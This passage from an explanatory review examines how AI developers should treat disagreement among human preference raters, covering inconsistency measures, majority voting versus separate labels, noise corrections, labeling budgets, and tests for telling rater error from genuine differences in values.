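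The 44 cases also can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The greeting alone may account for three cases, since three scores make three pairs. The categories also rest on the researchers' judgment. They labeled all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, mainly because they thought nobody could plausibly have a preference about such content, so the match between generic content and non-attitudes adds little evidence.

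The paper also states that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs (the median), which is hard to reconcile with the 20% above. The 56% probably comes from a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs, described in an appendix, that seems to include different responses to the same prompt. A rater who scores a good response and a bad one differently isn't being inconsistent.

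### Two requests to sabotage a reactor

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the same 150 prompts for harm, from 0 (harmless) to 100 (most harmful). No prompt appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar meanings and found seven pairs. They judged that three pairs made the same request in different words and that in the other four, one prompt was more harmful.

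In one of the three equivalent pairs, one prompt asked for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and rapidly increase its reactivity while ignoring alarms. The other asked for a plan to maximize the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One rater scored the first 100 and the second 0.

Across the three equivalent pairs, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The rate depended heavily on the subject:

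| Equivalent pair | Paired ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|
| Sabotaging a reactor | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app by taking it apart | 22.2% |
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% |

Almost everyone considered the Goldman Sachs questions harmless, so there was little room for their scores to vary.

The reactor prompts may not be equivalent. Raters scored the first prompt 15 points higher on average. "Ignoring alarms" sounds reckless, while maximizing power could be an engineer's ordinary goal until the reader reaches the words about suppressing shutdown. That difference could justify a modest gap in scores, but hardly one of 100 points. The rater may have reacted to the wording, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, or not finished reading the second prompt. The researchers reply that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks, but a rater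 can pass those checks and still skim one prompt out of 150.

The 16.7% is a better guide than the paper's overall figure for PluriHarms, which counts 36% of all 673 paired ratings as inconsistent. The 36% includes ratings of the four pairs in which one prompt was supposed to be worse. For example, raters should have scored a request for pupils' personal details higher than a question about how a school records grades. According to an appendix, the correct response to these pairs was a gap of more than 15 points in the expected direction, and 106 paired ratings met that standard. Nearly half of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings therefore seem to be what the researchers expected.

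Some ratings on these four pairs look like mistakes. One person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version that included the cat's injuries. In 7.9% of the paired ratings, the supposedly milder prompt scored more than 15 points higher. However, only one researcher decided which prompt counted as worse, and seven pairs are too few to show how raters treat requests in general.

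### Removing half the raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If so, a developer who kept every rater would often train on a verdict that the more consistent raters rejected. But this result depends on a measure of inconsistency different from the one used for the reactor and the greeting.

The researchers first grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and theme they calculated

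inconsistency ratio = (variance of the rater's scores within the theme) / (average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores)

Variance measures how spread out scores are. A low ratio means the rater gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores varied as much within the theme as across random prompts.

The measure can penalize careful judgment. Suppose two raters each score a mild and a severe prompt about self-harm, and a mild and a severe prompt about privacy. The first judges by topic and gives both self-harm prompts 90 and both privacy prompts 30. The second judges by severity and gives both mild prompts 10 and both severe prompts 95. The first rater's ratio is zero and the second's is above 1, so the measure penalizes the second rater, even though only that rater distinguished a question about warning signs from a request for instructions.

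This matters for PluriHarms because Li and colleagues chose prompts that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters with low ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and concluded that inconsistency makes verdicts more permissive. Another explanation is that people who consider everything on a sensitive topic dangerous give uniformly high scores. If so, removing raters with higher ratios would make the verdicts stricter without making them more careful.

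The filter was also severe, removing every rater above the median, or half the pool, although the paper's discussion refers to removing "only the most inconsistent" raters. The researchers then simulated panels of five and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. According to the appendix, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when the panels came from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, which may be where the headline figure comes from, but the paper doesn't say so. It also doesn't report how many verdicts would change if a team dropped half the raters at random.

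Nor did Ghafouri and colleagues train a model on the filtered labels. They describe it as an open question whether filtering or weighting raters this way would improve a reward model. (An earlier section covers methods that weight raters by estimated reliability.)

A rater's age, education, politics, psychological traits and experience of online abuse each explained little of the variation in the inconsistency ratio. A company therefore can't find inconsistent raters by screening for these characteristics, and the result doesn't support the suspicion that a particular group is less reliable. With only 97 raters, the analysis could have missed small differences.

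Li and colleagues read the disagreement in the same ratings as a sign of differing values. They found that people who had experienced more online abuse tended to give higher harm scores, and more educated people tended to give lower ones. But raters' traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation lies between prompts, which limits how much any trait can explain. The links they found are evidence that some disagreement is systematic. The rest could come from values that the questionnaires missed, or from raters who would have scored the same prompt differently on another day.

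### When two answers both win a majority

A different argument for pluralism starts from which responses raters find acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 20 Malaysians 107 prompts about Malaysian life, including religion, language and work. Each prompt came with three responses, and three raters judged whether each response was acceptable. A rater could accept any number of the responses, from none to all three.

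On 85 prompts (79.4%), at least two responses won a majority. A developer who kept only the most popular response would discard another that most raters had also accepted. On 44 prompts, responses tied for most popular, so choosing a winner would have been arbitrary.

Chua and colleagues treat this as evidence that Malaysians judge responses through different cultural, religious or regional frames, all of them legitimate. But raters accepted most of what they saw, and a high rate of acceptance would produce many such prompts by itself. The calculation takes three steps:

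1. Raters accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, so the acceptance rate is p = 625/963 = 0.649.
2. If each rater accepts each response independently at this rate, a response wins at least two of three votes with probability q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.717.
3. At least two of the three responses to a prompt then win a majority with probability 3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 0.805.

Independent acceptance would therefore give about 80%, almost exactly what the study found. The whole distribution is close to what this simple model predicts:

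| Responses that won a majority | Prompts in the study | Prompts expected from independent acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2.4 |
| One | 21 | 18.4 |
| Two | 44 | 46.7 |
| Three | 41 | 39.4 |

The study reports the first two counts, and the other two follow from its totals. The result is similar when acceptance must be unanimous. Two or more responses won all three votes on 21.5% of prompts, and the same model predicts 18.3%, a difference of about three prompts.

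Raters who read carefully and found about two-thirds of the responses acceptable could produce the same counts as raters who clicked at random. The 79% alone isn't enough to tell whether the raters had different frames, had undemanding standards, or weren't paying attention.

Chua and colleagues considered whether raters had accepted responses indiscriminately. They found that raters who accepted more responses agreed with the consensus about as often as those who accepted fewer, with agreement rates between 71% and 100%. However, each rater's own vote counts towards the majority. If raters accepted responses independently of one another, a response that one rater accepted would win a majority unless both of the others rejected it, which would happen 12% of the time. If the study measured how often a rater's accepted responses won, chance would produce a rate near 88%.

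The evidence for the claim about frames therefore has to come from the raters' written reasons. Chua and colleagues give four examples. In one, the prompt was about a village proverb. All three raters accepted a response that gave practical advice, and two also accepted one that explained the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult. The second response clearly had its own merit, so discarding it would lose something.

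But the two people who accepted the cultural explanation had also accepted the practical advice. In the other three examples, every rater accepted the winning response, so anyone who accepted the other response had accepted both. The four examples show that one person can see merit in two answers. To show that different people hold different frames, the study would need reasons from raters who accepted one response and rejected the other on cultural or religious grounds. Chua and colleagues collected a reason for every rating, so a systematic comparison should be possible, but they present their four examples as illustrations.

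The responses may also have been too similar for such a test. The researchers asked three language models to agree, disagree and take a balanced position, but on sensitive subjects the models sometimes all gave cautious answers. On the other hand, assigning prompts at random may have hidden some real differences, because a question about Sabah could go to three people who had never lived there. Chua and colleagues think their 79% is probably an underestimate for this reason.

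The finding does support a practical change that doesn't depend on frames. When several responses are acceptable, the rule that only one can win discards good answers. A developer can instead hold a separate majority vote on each response and keep all that pass.

### When the majority is biased

A team can also make the opposite mistake and throw out valid dissent as noise. Suppose a user in a wheelchair asks for an accessible hotel, and the response recommends one with "just one small step at the entrance". Four raters make the same error and approve it. The fifth uses a wheelchair and marks the response as wrong, because she knows from experience that one step is enough to keep her out.

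How often a vote catches this error depends on whom the company recruits, even when the response is the same. Suppose 90% of raters with this experience notice the problem and 20% of other raters do. If one rater in ten has the experience, a randomly chosen rater notices the problem 27% of the time, and the majority of a panel of five catches it only 13% of the time. The majority catches it 59% of the time if half the pool has the experience, and 99% of the time if every rater does.

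Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, argue that this happens throughout data labeling. They reviewed 346 papers from seven research conferences between 2020 and 2025 and concluded that majority voting typically favors a Western, white, male perspective. In one study they cite, raters were much more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group. In another, people from a region often flagged exaggerated depictions of it as harmful, while outsiders might call the same depictions representative. In a third, people with direct experience of a subject labeled it more accurately than paid crowdworkers.

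Consistency checks don't protect against sincere mistakes and prejudices, because people tend to repeat them. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can rate consistently while answering different questions.

Cleaning the data can make the bias worse. Munir and colleagues cite evidence that filters often delete the outliers that experts or frontline workers consider most important.

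This is a strong objection to majority voting with a narrow pool, but it doesn't support keeping every label. The wheelchair user's label should prevail because she is right about the entrance. If the developer stored the result as 80% approval and 20% disapproval, the four mistaken labels would be treated as a valid perspective, and hers would get too little weight. Experience is valuable in such cases as a form of expertise, and a team can check whether it makes people more accurate.

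The case is different when raters disagree about whether a joke about disability is acceptable in a wedding speech. Wheelchair users may know better how such jokes affect people, and they have more at stake. But two of them may still disagree, and nobody can check who is right the way they could by inspecting the entrance. Separate labels are most useful here, provided the raters had thought about what they were scoring.

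Munir and colleagues also cite a study in which changing the makeup of a simulated jury changed 14% of verdicts on whether comments were toxic. Like the reversals after filtering in PluriHarms, this shows that the outcome depends on who votes, but it doesn't show which jury was right.

Munir and colleagues call disagreement a "high-fidelity signal", but their review also gives reasons to distrust some minority labels. Workers who fear losing their pay try to guess what the client wants, which can create insincere agreement. Payment by the task rewards quick, generic answers, which can produce careless dissent as well as careless agreement. Labels collected under these conditions may be a poor record of anyone's views. Munir and colleagues don't estimate how much disagreement comes from haste and how much from experience or values.

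### Finding out why a rater dissented

A 4–1 split looks the same whether the fifth rater misclicked, dislikes foreigners, or is drawing on experience of using a wheelchair. A team needs evidence to keep the fifth label as a perspective, just as it needs evidence of an error, such as a missed sentence or a false belief, to discard it.

As with reports of factual errors, a rater's written reason is often the most direct evidence. It can also reveal a prejudice, such as "I wouldn't trust a doctor with that name". The company can refuse to train on that label even if the rater is sincere and would repeat it. If the rater can't give a reason, the label might still express a real taste. Showing the rater the item again, a test described in a later section, can help distinguish a stable taste from a random click.

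A pattern across many people can also show that a disagreement is more than noise. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians, who split 49% to 48% between keeping special privileges for Bumiputera, which covers Malays and indigenous groups, and treating everyone equally. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia supported equal treatment. Random answers would not line up with ethnicity and region like this, so the survey is much better evidence of differing values than a 2–1 vote on a single response.

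Such a pattern doesn't settle what a developer should do with the labels, because a prejudice can also be common in one group and rare in another. The developer has to decide which reasons it is willing to act on and defend that choice. When it finds neither a reason for the dissent nor a pattern in it, it should record the dissent as unexplained, not as an error or a difference in values.

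## If there is one right answer, should labels be merged before training?

Even when an item has one right answer, merging the raters' labels into a majority label discards the margin of the vote, which a training algorithm can also learn from. Whether a model learns more from majority labels or separate labels depends largely on how well the developer can describe the raters' mistakes.

### One true rule and several noisy raters

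Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, study a case in which a correct label always exists. A list of numbers, x, describes each item, and a true rule, θ, turns those numbers into a weighted sum, θ·x. The correct label is A if the sum is positive and B if it is negative. Every rater follows this rule, but with noise:

P(rater picks A) = σ(θ·x)

The noise curve, σ, equals 0.5 when the sum is zero and is above 0.5 whenever A is correct. Raters are therefore close to guessing on items whose sum is near zero and more often right than wrong on the others. If σ is the logistic function and x describes the difference between two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with weighted sums as scores.

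The model leaves out items on which most raters believe a myth. On those, majority labels and separate labels would both teach the myth.

Suppose m raters label each of n items. The developer can fit the rule to all n × m labels or only to the n majority labels. The first method ignores who gave which label, so it is equivalent to training on soft labels. Cheng and colleagues ask how closely the learned rule matches the true one in direction, which determines the label it gives each item, and in scale, which determines how confident it is.

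The table gives their results for many items whose features follow a normal distribution. Variance here means how much the direction would change if the team repeated the project with new items.

| Noise curve the developer assumes | Training labels | Variance as m grows | Confidence as m grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Separate | Falls as 1/m | Matches the raters |
| Correct | Majority | Falls as 1/√m | Inflated in proportion to √m |
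| Wrong | Separate | Stops falling | Settles at a fixed level, which may be wrong |
| Wrong | Majority | Falls as 1/√m | Inflated in proportion to √m |

With the correct curve, doubling the number of raters halves the variance for separate labels but cuts it by only about 29% for majority labels. To halve it with majority labels, the team needs four times as many raters.

Merging labels by majority vote makes close calls harder to distinguish from easy ones. Suppose 60% of raters would get one item right and 90% would get another right. Separate labels show that the first item lies closer to the boundary between A and B, which helps the model locate that boundary. With 25 raters, the majority is right on the first item 85% of the time and on the second almost always, so the two look much more alike. Only items very close to the boundary still produce uncertain majority votes, and these make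 up roughly 1/√m of the data, where m is the number of raters per item.

This advantage of separate labels is larger when most items are easy than when most are close calls. If nearly all items are very easy, adding raters can even make the rule learned from majority labels less stable, because many different rules fit the cleaned labels almost perfectly.

### Confidence in what?

When most raters prefer A, a majority vote picks it more often than a single rater does, and a model trained on majority labels learns roughly the higher rate. If 70% of raters would pick A, a majority vote among nine raters picks it 90% of the time, so the model's probability moves towards 90%.

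Cheng and colleagues call this poor calibration because they compare the model's probabilities with the raters' choices. That is the right comparison for a developer who wants to predict what users will prefer. On a question of fact, though, the 70% is the share of raters who chose A, not the probability that A is correct. If the raters' errors are independent, a 70–30 split in a large panel means A is almost certainly correct, and a model that gives A a probability of only 70% is underconfident.

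Merging labels by majority vote inflates a reward model's confidence. This does more harm when raters share an error, because the model also becomes too confident in wrong answers. Inflated confidence also makes a vote a poor choice for labels of overall preference, where reward models already score two responses too far apart when raters disagree about which is better.

If the scores are wrong only in scale, the developer can multiply them all by one number, chosen so that the model's probabilities match the results on items with checked answers. The developer can't work out that number from majority labels alone. Cheng and colleagues prove that different combinations of rule scale, noise curve and panel size can produce exactly the same majority labels, so a team that has discarded the votes and no longer knows how many raters it used can't tell which combination produced its labels.

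### When the noise model is wrong

Suppose raters misclick on 5% of items, however obvious the answer is. The logistic curve doesn't allow for this, because it gives a wrong label on a very obvious item almost zero probability. Each such label therefore produces a large training loss, and training changes the model's rule to reduce that loss.

Across many items these changes tend to cancel out, but in any one dataset they don't cancel exactly. Hiring more raters for the same items doesn't help, since 5% of the new labels are misclicks as well. In the result that Cheng and colleagues prove, the variance with separate labels is proportional to

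(squared gap between the assumed and true noise curves) + (random label noise) / m

Both parts are averages over the items. More raters shrink only the second part, so beyond some point the developer needs more items instead.

A vote removes most of these misclicks before training. With nine raters, five or more misclick on only about one in 30,000 obvious items. The majority labels still follow a different curve from the one the developer assumed, but they become more reliable as m grows, so the direction keeps improving. This is the best theoretical argument for merging labels when a right answer exists, because few developers know exactly how their raters make mistakes.

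The result describes what happens as panels grow large. It doesn't give the panel size at which majority labels overtake separate ones, so it doesn't show that a vote among three raters beats three separate labels.

A developer can also try to learn the noise curve. Cheng and colleagues show that separate labels regain their faster 1/m improvement if the developer can estimate the curve, or each rater's reliability, accurately enough. Estimating each rater's reliability requires a record of who gave each label.

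### What the experiments measured

Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on 108 photographs of two similar blue birds, the Indigo Bunting and the Blue Grosbeak, with 39 labels per photograph. Models trained on separate labels made fewer classification errors and were better calibrated than models trained on majority labels.

Each bird belongs to one species, but the researchers counted errors by comparing the models' answers with the raters' labels. If most raters called a bunting a grosbeak, a model that identified it correctly would have scored worse. The experiment therefore shows that separate labels are better for predicting raters' answers, but it is weaker evidence that they are better for identifying birds.

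The same applies to their test on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images of animals and vehicles with about 50 labels each. Raters were unanimous on more than 80% of the images, and the two methods hardly differed on the full set. Separate labels did better on 441 harder images, where at most 90% of raters agreed.

In a third experiment the researchers did know the right answers, because they simulated the raters with a neural network whose accuracy they could adjust. Separate labels beat both majority labels and Dawid–Skene. However, the simulated raters followed the noise model that the separate-label method assumed. None of the three experiments deliberately tested the methods with a wrong noise model, so the case for the vote's robustness remains theoretical.

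### Noisy raters and small panels

*To Aggregate or Not?* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) draws a different dividing line, starting from how much error a vote removes. If three raters are each independently wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time, so the vote removes nearly half of the errors. If each is wrong 40% of the time, the majority is still wrong 35.2% of the time, so the vote removes about an eighth of them.

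Against this gain they set the loss of data, since three labels become one. For each method they derive an upper bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best possible one. The bound has a penalty for wrong labels and a penalty for limited data. Separate labels have the lower bound when

(fall in the label error rate from voting) / (1 − 1/√η) < √(log(1/δ) / (2N))

Here N is the number of items, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and η measures how much the additional labels are worth as extra data, where 1 means they are worth nothing. For 1,000 items and a 5% chance of failure, the right side is 0.039. Voting among three raters lowers the error rate by 0.096 if each is wrong 20% of the time, by 0.048 at 40%, and by 0.025 at 45%. Within this range, worse raters make the condition easier to meet. Wei and colleagues conclude that separate labels are preferable when raters are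 very noisy or few. The right side shrinks as N grows, which favors voting in large datasets.

This is a comparison of guarantees. A method with a better worst-case bound can still produce the worse model, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge.

The conclusion that small panels favor separate labels also needs care. Their formula for η gives 1 for a panel of three or five, which means the extra labels add nothing as data, so voting has the better bound whenever it reduces the error rate at all. The conclusion therefore rests on how the terms generally grow with the size of the panel, and on the experiments.

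Those experiments gave mixed results. On CIFAR-10N, where three people labeled each image and about 18% of labels were wrong, standard training reached 89.77% accuracy with separate labels and 89.52% with majority labels. Across three training losses, the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.71). The paper wrongly cites this high p-value as a reason to rank separate labels first. On CIFAR-10H, where 7% to 9% of labels were wrong, majority labels did significantly better. With 49 labels per image, they reached 81.66% accuracy, compared with 80.81% for separate labels.

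Cheng and colleagues got the opposite result from CIFAR-10H, but they selected hard images, fitted simpler models and scored them against the raters.

Preference labels are usually a choice between two options, so Wei and colleagues' two-class tasks are the closer comparison. Voting tended to do better on those tasks. With three simulated raters who were each wrong 40% of the time, majority labels did better on a breast cancer dataset (96.05% to 92.11%) but worse on a German credit dataset (65.75% to 68.25%). Wei and colleagues suggest that a vote removes noise more effectively when there are only two possible labels.

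### Correcting for a known error rate

If a developer knows how often raters pick the wrong response, it can allow for this in the training loss without taking a vote. Suppose raters reverse the correct label with probability ρ, whichever response is better. Write L(same) for the usual loss if the rater's label is correct and L(opposite) for the loss if the other label is. The corrected loss is

[(1 − ρ) × L(same) − ρ × L(opposite)] / (1 − 2ρ)

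With ρ = 0.2, this becomes 1.33 × L(same) − 0.33 × L(opposite). If A is correct, 80% of labels say A and 20% say B. The average weight on the loss for A is then 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, and the average weight on the loss for B is 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0, so on average the model trains as if every label were correct.

On the 4–1 Berlin Wall item, the five corrected losses add up to exactly five times the majority-label loss. The correction treats the single vote for 1991 as the one error in five that the developer expected. It would also treat the dissenting vote in a 4–1 split over two poems as an error, although that rater made no mistake. A developer should therefore use the correction only for questions with a right answer, and should measure ρ on similar questions.

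The method also becomes unstable as raters' labels approach random guesses. At ρ = 0.4 the weights are 3 and −2, and at ρ = 0.49 they are 25.5 and −24.5, so a few unusual labels can dominate training. Even at ρ = 0.2, an item with a 5–0 vote for A has a negative total weight on B, so the loss falls without limit as the model becomes more confident in A.

*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) avoids negative weights. It weights each possible answer by the probability that it is correct, given the label and the rater's record. A label from a rater who is right 80% of the time counts as 0.8 for the chosen answer and 0.2 for the other, and a label from someone who guesses counts as 0.5 for each. The paper reports that this works significantly better than the unbiased correction. With the usual log loss, however, the trained model is underconfident, because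 the method never treats any rater's label as fully correct.

Neither correction helps with shared errors, since both assume that no item is more deceptive than another.

### Three thousand labels

A team that hasn't bought its labels yet can choose between labeling more items and getting more labels per item. Suppose it can afford 3,000 labels from raters who are independently right 80% of the time.

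| How the team spends 3,000 labels | Items in the dataset | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per item | 3,000 | 2,400 | 600 |
| Three per item, majority label | 1,000 | 896 | 104 |
| Three per item, keep only unanimous items | 520 | 512 | 8 |

The cleanest dataset is also the smallest, and it will contain few hard items because raters disagree on those most often. A model can learn from noisy labels if the errors are random, because the correct labels all support the same rule and the errors don't consistently support any other.

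Khetan and colleagues derive a bound on the trained model's error in terms of the number of labels per item, r. For a fixed total number of labels, the bound is proportional to √r / (1 − 2β), where β is the average weight that training puts on the wrong answer. Lower is better, and filling in the formula for raters of known accuracy gives:

| Each rater's accuracy | One label per item | Three labels per item |
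|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.25 | 4.67 |
| 80% | 2.78 | 2.62 |
| 90% | 1.56 | 1.93 |

The two options are about equal when raters are 82.5% accurate, and Khetan and colleagues find that single labels are best above that accuracy. In their experiments, single labels also did better with much less accurate raters.

That result depends on their algorithm, which, like RE-PO, estimates each rater's skill from how well the rater agrees with the model it is training. It can do this even when no two raters label the same item. Dawid and Skene's method compares raters with each other, so it needs overlapping labels. In one simulation where only one rater in five knew the answers and the rest guessed, the first algorithm did best with one label per item, while Dawid and Skene's method improved as the number of labels per item rose from one to five. The first algorithm also needs many labels from each rater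 and a model that can learn the true rule.

Single labels also won on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs with labels from real crowdworkers, at a fixed budget of 35,000 labels.

The opposite advice can apply when raters are unreliable. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) added controlled amounts of noise to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. As the noise increased, relabeling old examples became more important than adding new ones.

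*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a smaller starting set gave a reward model almost no improvement, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily. The pairs also differed in how the project selected and checked them, so this wasn't a test of one label against three, but it is a reason not to buy cheap pairs of unknown quality. The project put the cost of an annotated pair at $0.10 to $0.70, so 3,000 pairs would cost $300 to $2,100. At that price, the team can afford to try both options in a pilot before committing a larger budget.

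A team can also get more from three-rater voting by asking two raters first and a third only if they disagree. The final label is always the one a full panel of three would have chosen, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. If raters are 80% accurate, two of them disagree on 32% of items, so each item needs 2.32 labels on average. The same 3,000 labels then cover about 1,290 items instead of 1,000. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) applies a more general rule, collecting labels for an item only until the estimated confidence in its label is high enough. In simulations, this let a fixed budget cover about 23% to 50% more data.

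### The best labels for a test set

It seems natural to use more raters per label in a test set than in a training set, and some projects do. The preference dataset *PrivacyAlign* (2026) averages 3.35 raters per test prompt and 2.47 per training prompt. In its MultiPref experiments, *ResponseRank* trains on one label chosen at random from the four for each pair, to imitate ordinary data collection, and tests on majority labels.

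Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that the best way to spend a fixed labeling budget, if the goal is to find the better of two binary classifiers, is to collect one label on each of many items rather than merge several labels per item by majority vote.

Suppose two reward models disagree on 5% of items, and the better one is right on 60% of those. If raters are 80% accurate and each of 3,000 items gets one label, the models disagree on about 150 items, and the label agrees with the better model on 56% of them. If each of 1,000 items gets three labels merged by majority vote, the models disagree on about 50 items, and the merged label agrees with the better model on 58% of them. The single labels identify the better model about 93% of the time, and the majority labels about 87%. Voting makes each label more accurate, but not by enough to make up for having 100 fewer items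 on which the models disagree.

This assumes that the raters' mistakes don't favor one of the models. If raters tend to miss errors in confident answers and one model is also biased toward such answers, adding items will only make the team surer of the wrong winner.

Finding the better model is also easier than measuring how good it is. If labels are 80% accurate, a model that is right 90% of the time will match them only 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). If the team knows the raters' error rate and their mistakes are independent of the model's, it can recover the true figure: (0.74 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.9. Otherwise it needs more accurate labels. This correction can't show which answers the model got wrong.

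### Training sets, test sets and audits

When training on questions of fact, a team should usually collect one label for most items if items are cheap and raters are right more than about 80% of the time. Having several raters label the same smaller set of items lets the team estimate how often raters are wrong. If raters are less accurate or items are scarce, it is worth paying for several labels per item.

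When a training set already has several labels per item, a team can decide whether to merge them by training on both versions and comparing the results on items with checked answers. Separate labels are the better starting point if the model has to predict how raters will split, or if the team has a good estimate of the raters' error rates. Majority labels suit a large panel whose members make independent mistakes that nobody can describe well. If the team has already confirmed the answer, for example by running the code or finding a reliable source, it should train on that answer instead of the majority label.

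A test set for ranking two systems should have many items with one label each. If the team wants to publish an accuracy figure or examine individual failures, it should spend more on getting each answer right, by adjudication where possible.

An audit, which checks how many labels in a dataset are wrong, needs more than one label per item. Two independent labels on a random sample give a first estimate of the error rate. If two equally good raters agree on 68% of items with two possible answers, and their errors are independent, each is right about 80% of the time. But raters can agree and both be wrong, so someone also has to check a sample against the evidence, including items the raters agreed on.

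### What to store

Even a team that trains only on majority labels should store every original label, because the originals can't be recovered from the majority. Each label should have a code that identifies the rater without revealing their name. The team should also record the exact question and the version of the instructions, since a later change to either can make old and new labels impossible to compare.

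The final label belongs in a separate field, with a note of whether it came from a vote, a test or adjudication. If someone later finds evidence that settles an item, the team can replace the final label, keep the votes, and see which raters were right. Raters' written reasons are also worth keeping. *PrivacyAlign* stores each rater's preference and written rationale, along with separate judgments on whether each response leaks sensitive information or omits something the task needs, and a description of what was leaked or omitted.

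## How can a team tell which items to put to a vote?

The size of a split doesn't show whether raters disagree because some made a mistake or because their preferences differ. If 100 raters have ten seconds to decide whether 37 × 48 is 1,776 or 1,676, they might split 60–40, with 40 choosing the wrong answer, 1,676. Another 100 might split the same way over whether a sympathy card should sound formal or warm, but the 40 who chose formal haven't made a mistake. Hiring more raters would give a more precise estimate of each split but wouldn't show which one comes from mistakes.

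A team therefore needs evidence besides the vote count. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most work. Each detects some causes of disagreement and misses others, so a team will often need more than one.

### Could any evidence settle the question?

Someone on the team can test an item in a few minutes, without new labels, by writing down what would prove one of its labels wrong. A calculator could settle the sum, but nothing could prove a label wrong for the condolence card. Even a survey of bereaved people would only show which tone is more popular.

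Kraus and Kroll sort whole tasks along similar lines. They expect one right answer when raters count how often a name appears in a document, and real differences of belief when raters identify sexist language. But one of their examples shows why a team also has to sort the items within a task. If raters are separating factual statements from evaluative religious speech, nearly all of them should call "Easter is a Christian holiday" factual, but Kraus and Kroll expect a split over a sentence that laments the misery in some men's eyes and is followed by "Bless them!"

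The test shows whether an answer exists, but not whether these raters can find it. It can also miss an ambiguity that nobody on the team has noticed. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used language models to repeat yes-or-no labeling tasks from 14 political science studies. When a model disagreed with a human rater, other human raters were often divided too, and the paper attributes much of this disagreement to ambiguity in the text or the labeling rule.

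*Judgment Sieve* (2023) distinguishes ambiguity in an item from disagreement between the people judging it. More context can help with ambiguity, while a more specific task, examples or discussion can help with disagreement.

### Would the same rater give the same label again?

To measure repeat consistency, a team shows some raters the same item again after a few weeks. This can distinguish between 60–40 splits that have different causes. If every rater guesses at the sum each time with a 60% chance of being right, they repeat their label only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If 60 raters prefer warm cards and 40 prefer formal ones, nearly all will repeat their choice.

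Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which raters contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. On a question with two options, raters would contradict themselves this often if each had a settled answer but chose the other option by mistake about 15% of the time. Two raters with the same settled answer would then also disagree about 25% of the time. A team should therefore compare how often raters contradict themselves with how often they contradict each other. If both rates are near 25%, mistakes alone could explain the disagreement. If raters contradict themselves 25% of the time but each other 40% of the time, lasting differences between them probably explain some of the disagreement.

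That lasting difference may still be an error. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the label that rater i gives item j on occasion t as

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here μ_j is the true label, β_j is error caused by the item's difficulty, ρ_i is the rater's stable tendency to err, and σ_ijt is a momentary slip. Repeating the item reveals only the slips. In one of the paper's examples, a rater first accepts and later rejects the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, which repeating the item would reveal. Another rater doesn't know the medicine and twice rejects the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures, so repeating the item would not reveal the error.

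A rater can also be consistent because they misread an instruction. According to *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), one of the four raters in the study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues chose "neither true nor false" most often, and another chose "false" most often. A preference for "neither" could come from a strict but reasonable reading of the task or from a misunderstanding of it, and in either case it would persist in a repeat test.

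If a company keeps records of its raters' past work, it can look for likely errors without collecting repeat ratings. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks* (Peters, Hashemi and Rae, 2023) used 42,611 ratings of search results that experts had checked. Its model predicted errors from details such as a rater's past error rate and the time spent on the item. The model reached an AUC of 0.65 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. For music searches, checking the most suspicious labels first made audits 40% more efficient. The method counts any departure from the experts' reading of the guidelines as an error, so it suits questions that the guidelines settle.

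### Does the rater stand by the reason?

The two-round study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues tests whether raters still accept their own reasoning. Its dataset, VariErr, contains 1,933 explanations from the first round and 7,732 judgments of them from the second. Earlier raters had disagreed on all 500 items, so the results describe difficult items rather than typical ones.

The raters gave 878 labels, counting each label once per item. They withdrew 129 of these (14.7%). A label counted as withdrawn if no rater who had given it still accepted their own explanation for it. The other 749 labels average 1.5 per item, so plenty of valid disagreement remained after the review.

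The error rate depends heavily on who judges the labels. If a label counts as valid only when most of the other three raters accept an explanation for it, 236 labels (26.9%) count as errors. Raters may be too generous to their own reasoning, but colleagues may also reject a sound reading because they hadn't thought of it.

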